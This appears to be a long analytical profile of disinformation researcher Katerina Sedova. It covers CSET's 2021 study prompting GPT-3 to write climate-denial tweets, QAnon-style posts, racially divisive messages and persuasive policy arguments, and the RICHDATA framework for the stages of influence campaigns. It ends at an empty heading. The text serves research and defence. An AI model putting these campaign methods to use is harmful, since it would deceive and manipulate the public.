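# Katerina Sedova: career and research on disinformation and AI

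## Education and career, from Microsoft to the Atlantic Council

Katerina Sedova is a disinformation researcher and former Microsoft engineer. She is a nonresident senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Earlier she worked on Russian information manipulation at the US State Department, and before that she was a research fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. She published her work on AI while at CSET. In May 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT, she and her colleagues published a study of how well GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could write disinformation.

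At CSET she was part of the CyberAI Project. *CyberAI*, CSET's overview of that research, lists the use of AI in cyber operations, the ways AI can fail there, competition between states, and the chance that AI will amplify disinformation campaigns.

The terms "disinformation", "influence operation" and "language model" recur in all of this work. Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone spreads on purpose. *Digital Hydra* (Agarwal, Bandeli and colleagues, 2017), a study to which Sedova contributed, includes the intention to mislead in its definition, which separates disinformation from honest error. *Weapons of Mass Distraction* (Nemr and Gangware, 2019) adds that disinformation can consist of true facts, pieced together to give a distorted picture. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines an influence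 operation as a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience, so the deception may be about who is speaking rather than what they say. A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that writes new text in response to a prompt.

### The biographies as evidence

Almost everything public about Sedova's career comes from four short biographies, all titled *Katerina Sedova*. TechCongress, a programme that places technologists in congressional offices, published the one with the most detail on her early career. CSET's is an alumni profile, and MIT Technology Review's is a speaker biography for a 2021 event. The Atlantic Council's is the fullest and most recent. None of them gives a date for any of her jobs or degrees.

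People usually supply their own professional biographies, or at least approve them. MIT Technology Review printed Sedova's CSET biography nearly word for word, with "works" where the alumni profile now has "worked", so the two should count as one source. This is no reason to doubt that she held these positions, since an employer knows whom it employed, and an invented Senate fellowship or embassy tour would be easy to catch.

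The Atlantic Council calls her "a leading expert" and her reports "influential", and lists news organisations that have quoted her, including the Washington Post, NPR and BBC World News. It gives no dates or titles for those appearances and no example of an official or company acting on her findings. Citations would be better evidence of her influence, though some come from her own work. Goldstein and colleagues cite the 2021 GPT-3 study more than once, but Sedova is an author of both works.

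The dates have to come from other evidence: title pages, acknowledgements, patent records and, for one job, which party controlled the Senate.

### Microsoft

Sedova earned a BA in political science from California State University. Only the Atlantic Council names the campus, Stanislaus. She then began her career at Microsoft, where she stayed for thirteen years, according to TechCongress.

Biographies of Sedova describe her work at Microsoft somewhat differently. According to TechCongress, she led a team of engineers responsible for testing critical layers of the Internet Explorer browser through six releases of a product with 1.5 billion customers in 109 languages. She set the strategy for designing tests and managed checks of performance improvements and security features in the browser's networking code. CSET says more briefly that she led "engineering teams" in the browser's security,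 networking and performance components. The Atlantic Council says she led engineering teams in security and performance technologies "for internet platforms".

The latest account mentions several teams instead of one, omits the testing, and refers to platforms instead of the browser. None of these changes is clearly wrong, since test engineers are engineers and she could well have led more than one team in thirteen years. But someone who read only that account might think she built security products. The TechCongress account seems preferable because it is more specific and closer in time to the job.

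CSET mentions her "multiple patents awarded to Microsoft", which the Atlantic Council places in "cybersecurity technologies". Patent Leaderboard, a private index of US patents, lists two under *Katerina V. Sedova*, for Microsoft in Seattle: "Browser storage management", from September 2016, and "Power efficient callback patterns", from November 2016. Its entry for a co-inventor, *M. David Fields, Jr*, shows two more, both titled "Aligning script animations with display refresh", from October and November 2014. Each of the four patents has at least nine inventors.

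*Power Efficient Callback Patterns*, according to its abstract on RPX, describes an interface that lets a script on a web page ask the browser to call it back, or run a piece of its code, immediately, without naming a delay. The browser puts the request in its ordinary message queue and handles it in turn, without a system timer, which keeps pages responsive and uses less power. This patent concerns performance engineering, and the other three, judging by their titles, concern animation and storage rather than security. Sedova may hold other patents that support the Atlantic Council's wording, since the index entry under her own name covers only 2016.

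Sedova probably joined Microsoft by 2004 at the latest. According to TechCongress, she spent all thirteen years there before graduate school, and she had probably left by November 2017, when her first dated policy work came out. The grant dates of her patents do not show when she worked there, because patents often take years to be granted and inventors keep their credit after they leave.

### Georgetown and the NATO centre

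After working at Microsoft, Sedova earned a Master of Science in Foreign Service at Georgetown. TechCongress says she earned it with distinction, and CSET says she concentrated on strategic competition in cyberspace and on Russia, Ukraine and NATO. She speaks Ukrainian and Russian.

Her first known publication on disinformation came from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, a multinational body that does research for the alliance but does not speak for it. TechCongress credits her with co-writing a study there on Russian state-sponsored actors, their tactics and the vulnerability of social media platforms. No biography names the study, but it is very probably *Digital Hydra*, which Agarwal and colleagues published through the centre in November 2017. Its title page lists Sedova among the researchers, as a "Project Assistant". She wrote the first of its three main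 chapters, on how platforms differ, with Giorgio Bertolin, the social scientist who directed the project. It is unclear whether she did this before, during or after her Georgetown degree.

Bertolin and Sedova examined how manipulators could exploit each platform. Familiarity helped them on Facebook, where users tend to assume that a friend who shares a story is vouching for it. On Twitter, manipulators could use automation. Bertolin and Sedova reported that up to 15% of Twitter's users were automated accounts, and that the Riga centre had found a share of nearly 70% among Russian-language accounts posting about NATO in Poland and the Baltic states.

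The longest part of the chapter covers Russian social networks, which few Western readers knew. VKontakte, with 90 million monthly users in January 2017, had just begun to let advertisers shorten web addresses, which hid where a link led. Its lax security also made it the cheapest platform for creating bots. Odnoklassniki showed visitors a feed of jokes and cat videos, with occasional propaganda pictures of the Russian leader. Moi Mir let people register without confirming a phone number. Bertolin and Sedova concluded that malicious actors could use the Russian platforms more effectively than Western ones.

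The chapter lists weak points in a system, which is an engineer's way of looking at the problem. It relies on an inspection of the platforms' features and on other people's statistics. It is good evidence that these weak points existed in 2017, but much weaker evidence of how often anyone used them or whether their use changed opinions. The two authors don't mark who wrote which part, so it would be wrong to credit the Russian section to Sedova alone, even though it suits her language skills.

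### From government projects to the Senate and CSET

Before she worked for the State Department, Sedova worked on projects for it and the Department of Defense. Neither TechCongress nor CSET names the projects, but TechCongress describes them as research and "prototype solutions" on disinformation and situational awareness, while CSET says she published research and advised projects.

The one dated record from this period is an acknowledgment in *Weapons of Mass Distraction*, a review of state-sponsored disinformation that the consultancy Park Advisors published in March 2019 with support from the State Department's Global Engagement Center. Nemr and Gangware thank Sedova and four other subject matter experts for commenting on early drafts of selected excerpts. It is unclear whether this was one of the projects mentioned in her biographies. The acknowledgment shows that Nemr and Gangware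 regarded her as an expert on the subject by early 2019, though they take sole responsibility for the findings.

Sedova then served as a Senior Congressional Innovation Scholar with the minority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, according to TechCongress. CSET adds that she advised Senator Maggie Hassan on cybersecurity and technology policy and "drafted key legislation". Hassan is a Democrat who entered the Senate in January 2017, and the Democrats were in the minority there until January 2021, so Sedova's service must have begun between those dates.

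No biography names a bill that she drafted. The Atlantic Council says only that she "focused on cybersecurity legislation" and doesn't mention Hassan. Congress records who sponsored a bill but not which staff members wrote it, so her work would be hard to determine from public records. Attributing one of Hassan's cybersecurity bills to her because the subject fits would be a guess.

Sedova went from the Senate to CSET. She was there by May 2021, the date of the GPT-3 study, which is the earliest report in the dated list on her CSET profile. She probably arrived some months earlier, given the time such a study takes. A report on AI cooperation between China and Russia followed in August 2021. She also led two policy briefs that set out RICHDATA, a framework that breaks disinformation campaigns into stages. She was still a fellow in February 2022.

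Her last CSET publication came out in January 2023 and lists CSET as her affiliation, but she had already left. Goldstein and colleagues explain in the acknowledgements that she finished her part while a research fellow, before she entered US government service. She therefore moved between February 2022 and January 2023.

### The State Department and the Atlantic Council

The Atlantic Council biography is the only source for Sedova's years in government. According to it, she was a senior analytical coordinator, responsible for coordinating efforts against Russia's "foreign information manipulation and interference" abroad. Governments use that term for deceptive influence efforts by foreign states or their proxies. She also advised senior leadership and wrote reports exposing Russian disinformation tactics.

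The biography does not name her office or give the titles of the reports. Nothing places her at the Global Engagement Center, though it worked on the same subject and had supported the 2019 review whose acknowledgments include her. Government reports of this kind often appear without the names of the officials who wrote them, so matching one to her by its subject would also be guesswork. Her work may have had its most direct effect on policy in these years, but an outsider cannot identify any of it.

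Her service included a tour as assistant information officer at the US embassy in Kyiv, which the Atlantic Council says took place "during wartime". She supported public diplomacy (a government's communication with the public of another country), bilateral engagement and what the council calls information resilience. The wartime reference does little to date the tour, because Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and any posting she could have held after leaving CSET would have been during the war.

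By January 2026, the Atlantic Council had listed her as a fellow, in a biography that described her State Department job as past. She may have left the department or joined the council much earlier. She is a fellow in the Eurasia Center, which fits her work on Russia and Ukraine better than her work on AI. The council names no article, report or talk from her fellowship, and the most recent publication linked to her in any of the biographies is the joint report of January 2023.

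## Experiments on disinformation written by GPT-3

Sedova's experimental work on AI is in *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, which she wrote with Ben Buchanan, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser. CSET published it in May 2021. Buchanan directed the CyberAI Project when the report came out, according to Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), but Lohn and Musser's conference slides from that August, *Disinformation at Scale* (2021), list him as its former director. Lohn, an electrical engineer who had come from the RAND Corporation, was a senior fellow, and Musser, who had studied government at Georgetown, was a research analyst. The byline is alphabetical, so it doesn't show who did what.

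Sedova and three colleagues wanted to know whether automation could generate content for disinformation campaigns. OpenAI had not opened GPT-3 to the public, but it gave them free access. They experimented for six months, according to the Wired article *GPT-3 Can Write Disinformation Now—and Dupe Human Readers* (Knight, 2021). GPT-3 is now many generations out of date, so their results show what a 2020 model could do.

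### The human-machine team

GPT-3 writes by continuing a prompt, so the quality of its text depends partly on who wrote the prompt. Buchanan and colleagues therefore studied what they called a human-machine team, in which a person writes the prompt, reads the output, and selects or edits the parts worth using. Musser said at a CSET event that repeating this process quickly produced the best results, according to Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of ‘Dangerous’ Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale*.

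In one example from that event, GPT-3 wrote a news article about the June 2020 protest at Lafayette Park in Washington and called the president "Mayor Trump". A human editor can fix such a mistake in seconds. After vetting the article, the researchers shared it with colleagues at CSET, most of whom had difficulty telling whether a person or a machine had written it. This was an informal check on a single article, but the readers were policy researchers who had reason to be suspicious.

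The team used the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll farm" that employed hundreds of people and interfered in the 2016 US election, as its point of comparison. They concluded that no existing autonomous system could fully replace it, but thought that managers might one day instruct a machine instead of overseeing teams of writers, and then pick the most promising output. Buchanan told Axios that operators could also try many variants of a message and see which ones caught on.

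Some of the press coverage left out the role of human operators. The Next Web (2021) objected to Wired's headline because GPT-3 could not dupe people on its own. The objection to the headline was fair, but the report itself concluded that GPT-3 would help human operators and not replace them all.

### Five writing tasks

The team tested GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. They measured the public's reaction only for the last task, persuasion. They graded the other five largely by reading the output themselves or by using tools they built.

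The simplest task was narrative reiteration, which means producing many short messages on one theme. The team tested this with climate change denial and concluded that GPT-3 excelled with little human involvement. One of its tweets dismissed the activist Greta Thunberg as having a political agenda and no scientific standing. Musser told SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, that short messages suit GPT-3 because it tends to wander off topic in longer ones.

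Narrative elaboration was harder, because GPT-3 had to develop a whole story from a headline. The headlines came from the New York Times, the Epoch Times and the Chinese state-run Global Times, and each story had to match the outlet's style. The researchers built a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to judge the match. GPT-3's success rate was only 52% for the New York Times, according to an interview with Lohn on CSET's website. If the classifier had just those three outlets to choose from, random guessing would have scored about 33%.

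The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, by training it further on a small set of articles. It did significantly better than GPT-3 had without such training. Lohn said this took half an hour, so an operator could quickly get a particular house style even from a weaker model. However, the classifier measured only how closely an article resembled those in the New York Times, not whether it would convince readers. The team also found that GPT-3 wrote more consistently from extreme headlines than from neutral ones, which made it easier to control when writing propaganda than when writing ordinary news.

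For narrative manipulation, GPT-3 rewrote five Associated Press stories to lean strongly for or against a chosen side. Its version of the report on the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol described President Trump as saddened by the chaos and wanting his supporters to be peaceful. The rewrites scored lower for authenticity than the originals, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2021), which covered Lohn and Musser's talk at the Black Hat security conference. In their summary, Buchanan and colleagues say that GPT-3 performed "reasonably well" and that this part of the study was small. The journalist who interviewed Lohn thought the output was often a vague new story on a similar theme that kept little of the original's information. That would matter to an operator trying to twist a real event, but five articles are too few to show how often it happened.

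Narrative seeding meant inventing new stories that could become the basis of a conspiracy theory. The researchers had GPT-3 imitate the posts behind QAnon, a conspiracy movement whose followers interpret cryptic messages from a supposed government insider. GPT-3 easily matched the style and used the movement's usual villains, such as Hillary Clinton. In a passage that Vice quotes, the researchers pointed out that GPT-3's lapses in consistency suit the vague and sometimes nonsensical manner of QAnon posts, and that false statements are no drawback in a conspiracy theory. For ethical reasons they did not try the posts on the public, so they could not say whether anyone would have followed them.

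The remaining writing task was narrative wedging, which means targeting members of a group, often defined by race or religion, with messages meant to prompt some action or deepen a division. In minutes, a human-machine team could write messages of this kind that the researchers judged credible, and GPT-3 used stereotypes and racist language in them. Vice took the result to mean that GPT-3 could help turn online activity into real-world action, which goes further than the evidence because nobody measured whether the messages prompted any action.

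### The persuasion survey

The sixth task, narrative persuasion, was the only one in which the researchers showed GPT-3's writing to an audience. They had GPT-3 write short arguments for and against two policies: withdrawing the remaining US troops from Afghanistan and imposing sanctions on China. One message called the Afghan war fruitless and blamed it for the national debt. Another called sanctions "senseless self-harm" that would make it harder to work with China on climate change. People chose which messages to use, and the team tailored some to readers' political leanings.

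The researchers showed the messages to Americans and compared the readers' opinions with those of a control group. Dunhill (2021), in *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input*, gives the sample size as 1,171, while Infosecurity Magazine gives "around 1700", a figure from the conference talk. 1,171 is more likely to be right, but the difference hardly affects what the survey can show.

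The most quoted finding is that the percentage of respondents opposed to sanctions on China doubled after they had seen five short messages. Buchanan and colleagues don't give the two percentages in their summary. They matter because a rise from 30% to 60% would turn a minority into a majority, while a rise from 10% to 20% would not.

News reports give smaller figures than the doubling, which would be a 100% increase. According to Breaking Defense, people who read the arguments against sanctions were 50% more likely than the control group to oppose them. Dunhill reports that GPT-3's statements on one issue made readers 54% more likely to agree with the stance they had read. The reporters may have been describing different comparisons, or may have got them wrong. The doubling is the safer figure because it comes from the researchers' own summary, but the size of the effect is hard to judge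 without the percentages.

Readers also rated the messages at least somewhat convincing 63% of the time, and 70% of the time when a message agreed with what they already thought. These ratings are weaker evidence than the change in opinion, because someone can find an argument somewhat convincing without changing their view.

### Limits of the survey

Lohn and Musser told SC Media that they could not yet say whether GPT-3 was as convincing as a human writer, or whether any tweet that made an argument would sway people. Comparing readers with a control group shows only that reading something changed people's answers. To attribute the change to GPT-3's writing in particular, the survey would have needed another group that read messages by people, and perhaps one that read deliberately poor arguments.

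The choice of issues probably also made the messages more persuasive. SC Media describes them as topics that don't generally inflame partisan passions, and people with no firm opinion on sanctions are easier to persuade than people with a settled view on an issue such as abortion. A single survey also couldn't show how long the change in opinion lasted, which Musser named as one of several uncertainties.

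The 2021 survey also put its five messages directly in front of respondents. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses an older distinction from political science between receiving a message and then accepting it, both of which are needed for persuasion. The survey tested acceptance, whereas a real campaign must also reach people who are scrolling past many other posts, some of which argue the opposite.

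Buchanan and colleagues nevertheless called their results a "low-end estimate" of what systems like GPT-3 could offer, because a hostile government would have more money and technical skill, and no ethical constraints. This is convincing for the writing, since four researchers with borrowed access to one model had surely not found the limit of what it could produce, and later models are far better. It is less convincing for the effect on opinion. The survey guaranteed that people would pay attention to the messages, so the study could easily have overestimated how far such propaganda would move a population.

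### Why they advised acting against fake accounts

The report's main recommendation was to target the infrastructure that spreads disinformation, such as fake social media accounts, rather than try to identify who or what wrote the messages, because GPT-3's text was too hard to tell apart from human writing. Social media posts also carry no metadata marking them as machine-written, a point from the report cited in Global Government Forum's *AI could scale up disinformation campaigns, researchers warn* (2021).

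A later experiment supports their view of what human readers can detect. In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale and colleagues (2023) showed 697 people a mixture of real tweets and tweets written by GPT-3 on subjects such as vaccine safety, climate change and 5G. The participants could not tell which were which. Software might still detect GPT-3's writing, but Lohn saw very little hope of that.

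Accounts are a better target because GPT-3 doesn't supply them. In their slides, Lohn and Musser give the example of a campaign that wants to write 1% of the messages on a platform with 850 million a day. It would need 8.5 million messages daily, which would take about 350,000 accounts each posting 24 times a day. They estimate that the computing would cost $65 million a year, which a large state could afford, but hundreds of thousands of accounts that all post every hour are hard to hide.

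At the CSET event, Sedova warned that models like GPT-3 were already spreading and that developers were releasing clones. She said that more than 90% of GPT-3's training data was in English, but that others had built models in languages including Chinese, Russian, Korean and French. OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-3 would therefore have done little to stop a foreign government. According to Breaking Defense, she also said that technology and law would not be enough, and that defenders had to think about "the human at the end of the message". The survey partly supports this, since the messages worked on people who had no particular reason to distrust them, but the experiments did not test ways to make readers more resistant.

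### What later experiments found

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3 with human propagandists in *How Persuasive Is AI-generated Propaganda?* They took six English-language articles that covert foreign campaigns had published and had GPT-3 write articles on the same topics. They summed up each topic in a thesis, such as the claim that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US-Mexico border. The 8,221 US adults in the study first rated some of the theses without having read anything, then read an article by a propagandist or by GPT-3.

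Among participants who read no article, 24.4% agreed with a thesis, compared with 47.4% of those who read real propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. GPT-3 therefore raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points, about five-sixths of the 23-point increase from the original propaganda. When a person fluent in English edited the prompts or picked the best articles, GPT-3's articles were as persuasive as the original propaganda under some conditions. This is much stronger evidence for the effectiveness of human-machine teams than anything in the 2021 report. However, participants read the articles in a survey, so the experiment did not show whether people would pay attention to them elsewhere.

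Research on tailored messages has been less favourable to the 2021 team's approach. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting findings. One group found that messages fitted to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while a larger set of experiments found only small gains from personalisation and much larger ones from filling messages with facts.

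By then researchers had moved from studying single messages to studying conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that talking with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a message it had written, depending on the model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversations' immediate effect remained. This partly resolves Musser's uncertainty about how long the effects last, though for a newer model and a different format.

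Later research tested AI against stronger human opponents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. AI moved opinions on British policy issues 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and stood to win cash prizes. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children, so its advantage extended to people's actions as well as their survey answers.

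Much of that advantage came from speed and volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Buchanan and his co-authors had expected scale to be GPT-3's main strength, but they meant the number of messages a campaign could send, whereas here scale helped within a single conversation.

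## Studies of past campaigns and of Chinese-Russian cooperation on AI

The GPT-3 experiments covered only the writing of disinformation. Sedova then led the work most closely associated with her, a study of whole campaigns, from choosing an audience to getting people to act. CSET published it in December 2021 as two policy briefs titled *AI and the Future of Disinformation Campaigns*. The first, *The RICHDATA Framework*, describes how human operators run a campaign. The second, *A Threat Model*, covers where AI could help them. Sedova wrote both with Christine McNeill, Aurora Johnson, Aditi Joshi and Ido Wulkan.

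### The kill chain idea

A kill chain breaks an attack into the steps an attacker must complete. Engineers at the defence company Lockheed Martin brought the military term into cybersecurity in 2011 with their Intrusion Kill Chain. Someone who wants to steal confidential emails, for example, has to study the target, prepare malicious software, deliver it, get it to run and keep control of the machine before copying anything. The defender can stop the theft by blocking any of these steps, and blocking an early one usually costs less than cleaning up afterwards.

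Others had applied the kill chain to disinformation before Sedova's team did. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) lists CSET's kill chain alongside ones for influence operations by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, the former FBI agent Clint Watts and the Credibility Coalition, a group of researchers. *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (2025) covers at least ten frameworks, including a kill chain from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and a ten-step one from researchers at Meta. When the first brief came out, OODA Loop's *CSET Introduces a "Disinformation Kill Chain"* described the field as being in a "naming and framing" phase.

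### The stages of RICHDATA

RICHDATA has seven stages, and most of its letters come from their names. Sedova and her co-authors illustrated the techniques with case studies, but a later campaign is a better test because they could not have shaped the framework to fit it. In late 2023 a false story spread about a yacht belonging to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Lyndell (2026), in *Putin's "Doppelgängers"*, an investigation for the Russian outlet The Insider, attributes the story to Doppelgänger, a Russian network known for passing off fake articles as the work of real foreign news organisations.

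The first stage is reconnaissance, in which operators study the people they want to manipulate. Doppelgänger's staff looked for the most sensitive issues in each country, and the yacht story played on American resentment about the cost of helping Ukraine.

Operators then need infrastructure, meaning accounts, believable personas, groups and other messengers. One messenger for the yacht story was DC Weekly, a fake news site founded by John Mark Dougan, a former US Marine who lives in Russia. Doppelgänger's web infrastructure is much larger. DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) describes layers of websites with separate functions, including a central group that stores the stories and keeps their messages consistent.

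The third stage is content, which can be anything from a long article to a meme. Here it was an article citing documents from a "Mediterranean Association of Yacht Brokers". Deployment means releasing that content online. The Russian newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda ran the story, and an English version appeared on DC Weekly.

During amplification, stories reach a wider audience through bots, platform algorithms and tricks that get real people to share them. About two weeks after the story was published, politicians were spreading it without being paid to. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, reposted it on X.

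The next step is sustained engagement, or trolling, in which operators argue with people who don't know who they are dealing with. Sedova and her co-authors call it "the disinformation equivalent of hand-to-hand combat". The yacht story doesn't seem to have needed much trolling, since elected politicians were already repeating the claim.

The last stage, actualization, is when a campaign changes minds or gets people to act. The story came closest to this in December 2023, when JD Vance, then a senator, asked on Steve Bannon's podcast whether Americans should lose Social Security benefits so that one of Zelensky's ministers could buy "a bigger yacht". But Vance already opposed aid to Ukraine. The Internet Research Agency had gone further in May 2016. Two of its Facebook pages, one posing as Texan patriots and the other as American Muslims, advertised opposing protests outside an Islamic centre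 in Houston, and people turned up.

The evidence that Doppelgänger was responsible for the yacht story is not conclusive. Lyndell worked from hacked correspondence between Russia's Presidential Administration and the Agency for Social Design, which coordinated the network. The agency had collected reposts of the story, along with attempts to debunk it, in a folder on Doppelgänger's work intended for the administration. The folder shows that the agency claimed the story as a success, but contractors have an incentive to claim successes when reporting to a client.

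### Where the team expected AI to help

In CSET's second brief, Sedova and her co-authors concluded that operators were already using AI and that a future of AI-powered campaigns was "likely inevitable". They thought such campaigns might not be very disruptive if societies acted in time.

They expected machine learning to help with reconnaissance by finding patterns in the data people leave online, so that operators could target individuals precisely. For content, they thought language models and deepfake tools, which make realistic fake video, audio or images, could already produce viral disinformation at scale. The same tools also help with infrastructure, because operators can use them to impersonate people and to create faces and text for fake personas. They were more tentative about trolling, writing that bots working with human operators "may soon" imitate how people behave online and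 send each target tailored messages.

The forecast for content had the most evidence, because Sedova and other colleagues had tested GPT-3's writing earlier that year. None of those tests involved a conversation, so the forecast for trolling was more speculative.

The team also named trends that would make matters worse. Foreign and domestic campaigns were becoming harder to tell apart, and governments were outsourcing campaigns to private companies. The yacht story fits both, since an American ran the English-language site and an agency coordinated for the Russian administration. Outsourcing had begun earlier. The University of Melbourne's *Understanding Mass Influence* (2023) describes the Internet Research Agency as a private enterprise that worked on the Russian government's behalf from 2013 to 2018.

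The brief has nine key recommendations, many of them for social media platforms. Sedova and her co-authors wanted platforms of every size to set up ways to find, disrupt and report campaigns, and to quickly share what they learned, because a campaign may run on several platforms at once. They also wanted platforms to let vetted researchers audit the algorithms that recommend content. They recommended that platforms and AI researchers work out how someone could abuse a product, and test their defences, before releasing it.

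The team argued that AI researchers should assume disinformation operators would misuse any research they released openly, and should agree on a way to weigh that risk before publishing. It asked Congress to limit hostile actors' access to user data, remove obstacles to sharing information about threats, and examine firms that sell influence. It also wanted Congress to build norms to discourage candidates for office from using these firms' AI tools. It advised news organisations to study how a campaign might feed them stories, and to find ways to report on disinformation without spreading it further. The team also proposed labels on chatbots, common standards for tracing the origin of synthetic media, and education for adults as well as schoolchildren.

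Most of this advice follows from the stages. Protecting user data, for instance, makes reconnaissance harder, and changing recommendation algorithms limits amplification. But the advice to the media can only help with outlets that want to avoid spreading falsehoods, which excludes Komsomolskaya Pravda. None of the key recommendations addresses politicians who repeat a false story, although this is how the yacht story entered American politics.

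### What a framework can and cannot do

Analysts can use a framework like RICHDATA to put a campaign's tactics in order, compare it with other campaigns, and look for ways to counter it at each stage. Graphika (2020), a company that maps social networks, describes an operation in Ghana that targeted Black communities in the United States, which it exposed in March 2020 with CNN, Twitter, Facebook and two Clemson University professors. A supposed human rights organisation ran the operation, and Facebook linked it to people associated with past activity by the Internet Research Agency. The operators were still building an audience, so they had barely got past the infrastructure stage. CSET published RICHDATA 21 months later, so the framework played no part in exposing the operation, but it does explain why the timing mattered.

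Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, cite Sedova's team and accept the case for defences at each stage of a disinformation campaign. But they point out that the stages overlap, repeat and run in parallel, and that a campaign can fool people its operators never studied. The main attraction of a kill chain is that blocking one stage, such as the delivery of malicious software, stops a hacker. Blocking one stage is less likely to stop a disinformation campaign, because an operator who loses one set of accounts can carry on with the rest.

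Loth and colleagues also note that frameworks of this kind mostly describe what operators do, not how their audience reacts. They asked 504 people to judge news items, some fake and some written by AI. Accuracy at spotting fake news was 71.2% over the first ten judgments but 60.9% over the 21st to 30th. The volume of news may therefore tire readers, an effect RICHDATA would not reveal. But Loth and colleagues pooled all participants' answers, and those who kept going may have differed from those who stopped early.

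RICHDATA also cannot measure a campaign's effect. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, separates effort, exposure and effect, and its researchers speak of "estimating" effects because the data are too poor for measurement. RICHDATA gives a detailed account of effort. Measuring exposure requires data on what users saw. A 2026 *Nature Human Behaviour* article that used such data, listed on CSMaP's *Foreign Influence Campaigns*, a New York University research page, found that deceptive networks reached at least 37 million Facebook users during the 2020 US elections, or 15% of the platform's active adult users in the country. We cannot infer from that figure whether anyone changed their mind. RICHDATA defines its final stage by an effect but provides no test for whether that effect occurred.

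Drawing a framework from known cases is also a problem because all of them were detected. Undetected campaigns may work differently and may be better. Adding more detected cases wouldn't solve this, but leaked documents help somewhat because they can reveal operations that the platforms missed.

### Sedova's own statements

Each brief has five authors, so neither can be read as Sedova's views alone. She discussed them in February 2022 at a CSET event with John Bansemer, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who by then directed the CyberAI Project. In its announcement, CSET calls her the reports' author, which reflects her leading role but leaves out the other four. CSET adds, in its own summary rather than a quotation from her, that AI could increase the speed, volume and reach of campaigns and tailor their messages more precisely. In a one-line notice, CSET says that she explained to the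 news site Grid how AI improves disinformation campaigns.

She spoke at more length in March 2022 on the Towards Data Science podcast, in a 54-minute episode titled *AI-powered disinformation, present and future*. It covered which tasks are easiest to automate, bots that seem authentic, businesses that sell influence, and a possible race to the bottom. The second brief covers largely the same subjects. The host, not Sedova, warns in the show notes that a system able to write an essay can also write fake news.

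Sedova's clearest statement of her own view is still from CSET's September 2021 webinar, where, Breaking Defense reported, she urged defenders to think about the person who receives the message. Three months later, the second brief ended on the same point, with "discerning humans" as the ultimate line of defence. Sedova may well have brought this idea to the brief, though her co-authors could have held it too.

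Later evidence gives some reason to doubt that awareness is enough. In the experiment by Loth and colleagues, people who were more familiar with fake news tended to be more suspicious of what they read but were hardly any better at judging it.

### Two Russian campaigns that used AI

AI-written disinformation did not become widespread at first. According to an essay published on CSET's website around mid-2022, which Sedova did not write, political deepfakes were largely absent from the 2020 US election. Simple editing and misleading captions were still far more common than AI-generated media. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a deepfake of Zelensky surrendering appeared on a hacked Ukrainian news site, but it was quickly debunked.

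By 2025 there was a clear case of large-scale AI-written propaganda. Euromaidan Press' *Digital occupation* reports on an investigation by OpenMinds, a company that studies information warfare, and the Digital Forensic Research Lab. The lab is part of the Atlantic Council, where Sedova is now a fellow, but nothing connects her to the investigation. The researchers found more than 3,600 bots that had posted over 316,000 AI-generated comments in Telegram channels linked to occupied parts of Ukraine. The bots posted another three million messages in wider Ukrainian and Russian groups.

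AI was used here for the content stage and, above all, for sustained engagement. Older bots posted the same message repeatedly, while these replied to particular users and adapted to the conversation, much as Sedova and her co-authors had said might happen soon. Some accounts also had AI-generated profile pictures, which belong to the infrastructure stage.

The network had about a hundredth as many accounts as the campaign Lohn and Musser imagined in 2021, but it concentrated on comment sections whose readers had largely lost access to Ukrainian media. The bots posted an average of 84 comments a day each, and some posted more than a thousand.

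Only one in three of the bots' comments was unique, and absurd usernames and stilted phrasing gave many of the accounts away. Euromaidan Press suggests that residents may come to see the Kremlin's position as the majority opinion. That is plausible in such an isolated place, but the figures count comments and don't measure what residents believe.

AI had more of a supporting role in the Doppelgänger network. According to Lyndell, political strategists and propagandists used it for reconnaissance, to identify each country's most sensitive issues, and designers made deepfakes for content. The network also used bots for amplification, for example to spread photographs of antisemitic graffiti that Russian agents had painted on buildings in Paris, though such bots don't necessarily involve AI.

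People still did much of the work. The Presidential Administration oversaw a team of hundreds, including Foreign Ministry staff and graduates of Moscow's main diplomatic university, who fabricated stories in several languages. Some fakes used very old methods. After the first round of France's 2024 parliamentary elections, Russian channels blamed left-wing protesters for a fire in the town of Bobigny. Their video spliced footage of the protests with a fire that had happened before the demonstration.

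Lyndell concludes that the network has had more failures than successes. The team was right about which stages AI would help with, but that help doesn't guarantee that a campaign will work. They said only that the change would come "soon", so it's hard to judge whether they expected it to come faster than it did.

### Chinese-Russian cooperation on AI

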